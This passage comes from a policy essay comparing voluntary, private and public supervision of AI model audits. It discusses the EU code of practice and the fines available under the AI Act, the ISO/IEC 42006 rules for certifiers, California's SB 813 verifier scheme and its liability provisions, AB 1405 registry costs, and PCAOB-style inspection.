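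Even with that commitment, the code doesn't require an outside audit of the whole company. Gomez and colleagues explain that Commitment 8 requires a signatory to make someone responsible for assurance about its risk management and to have the results reported to the board. The company may give that job to its own staff.

Signing the EU's code of practice is voluntary, and Meta refused. Companies that don't sign must show in another way that they comply with the AI Act. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers for breaching the Act, by up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. A developer with $20 billion in revenue could be fined up to $600 million, compared with $3 million for a repeat violation in Illinois. The Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it is the only authority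 described here that can order a second opinion.

### What ISO/IEC 42006 demands of certifying bodies

Private standards can also apply to auditors. A company can be certified under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organisation manages its AI systems, and ISO/IEC 42006 (2025) sets requirements for the bodies that issue the certificates.

ISO/IEC 42006 builds on a general standard for certifying bodies in every industry. The general standard bars a certifier from advising a company on its management system and then certifying the result. Someone who took no part in the audit must make the final decision on the certificate. The certifier returns every year and repeats the full audit every third year. ISO/IEC 42006 adds requirements specific to AI, chiefly that the audit team understands AI technology and its risks and that the certifier allows enough days for the audit.

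An accreditation body checks the certifier by reviewing its files and watching its auditors at work. This is closer to what PCAOB inspectors do than anything in the American AI laws is. But it covers only certifiers that seek accreditation, and others can still sell certificates to customers who don't know the difference.

BSI, the British standards body that published ISO/IEC 42006 in the UK, warned of a "wild west" of unchecked providers. It counted hundreds of UK firms offering AI assurance, as City AM's *British body tames AI audit frontier with world’s first global standard* reports, and AI developers provide many of these services. BSI sells certification, so it gains if customers grow wary of unaccredited rivals, but the worry is reasonable. The bigger limitation is that the certificate shows only that a company has an orderly process for managing AI risks. A developer could follow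 that process faithfully and still release a dangerous model, because the standard sets no limit on a model's capabilities.

### Voluntary, private or public supervision

Supporters of voluntary audits argue that detailed rules would soon be out of date and that developers understand the technology better than regulators do. The National Law Review suggests a compromise in which the law requires effective controls and independent testing but leaves the technical details open. This fits what is known about how audit criteria go out of date. But the need to update criteria doesn't explain why the auditor's independence or the duty to publish should also be left open, since neither depends on the latest model.

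For the largest developers, a shortage of experts is a stronger objection to compulsory audits than cost, which is small relative to what they earn. Gomez and colleagues rate audits of models as the most expensive kind because they need scarce AI safety specialists and repeated testing. Audits of the surrounding systems, such as access controls and incident response, can draw on existing computer security auditors. A legislature that made every kind of audit compulsory at once might get many poor ones, so it could start with the systems and add models as more specialists become available.

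Under private supervision, the state approves verifiers and the verifiers choose the methods, which could be updated faster than legislation. California's SB 813 follows this approach, and the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) names an organisation called Fathom as the bill's source. Developers may choose the most lenient approved verifier. California's agency can withdraw a verifier's designation, but the verifier's annual report covers its methods, governance and funding, not how often its clean verdicts turned out to be wrong.

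Liability was more sharply disputed. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes the bill as it stood in March 2025, when it would have given developers civil immunity for harm caused by a certified model. Immunity would have given developers a strong reason to volunteer for certification, but it would also have removed a reason to be careful. Suppose a model has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 billion in damage, and a $3 million safeguard would halve that chance. If the developer is liable, the safeguard saves it 0.005 × $1 billion, or $5 million, in expected damages, so it is worth buying. With immunity, the safeguard saves the developer nothing, and the public depends entirely on the verifier to insist on it.

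The enacted law drops the immunity. In a lawsuit over harm, an audit done to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. A weak audit may still help a developer by impressing a jury, while a good one can hurt a developer that did not act on the auditor's warning about the fault that caused the harm. That seems a fair balance, though it will give some developers a reason to prefer audits that find little.

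Public supervision has the best evidence behind it, mostly from the PCAOB, but it costs money. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reported an estimate of $5 million to $10 million a year for an earlier version of the registry. AB 1405 recovers its costs through fees on auditors. If only 20 auditors registered and the estimate still held, each would owe $250,000 to $500,000 a year, which a small nonprofit could hardly afford. Illinois instead divides its administrative costs among the large developers, and a registry funded that way wouldn't drive out auditors who can't afford such fees.

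AI inspectors would lack the detailed standards that PCAOB inspectors check audits against, so they often couldn't say whether an auditor's verdict was wrong. They could still check the audit file to see whether the auditor had read the test logs or only the manager's summary of them, who had chosen the sample, and which findings in the draft were missing from the published report.
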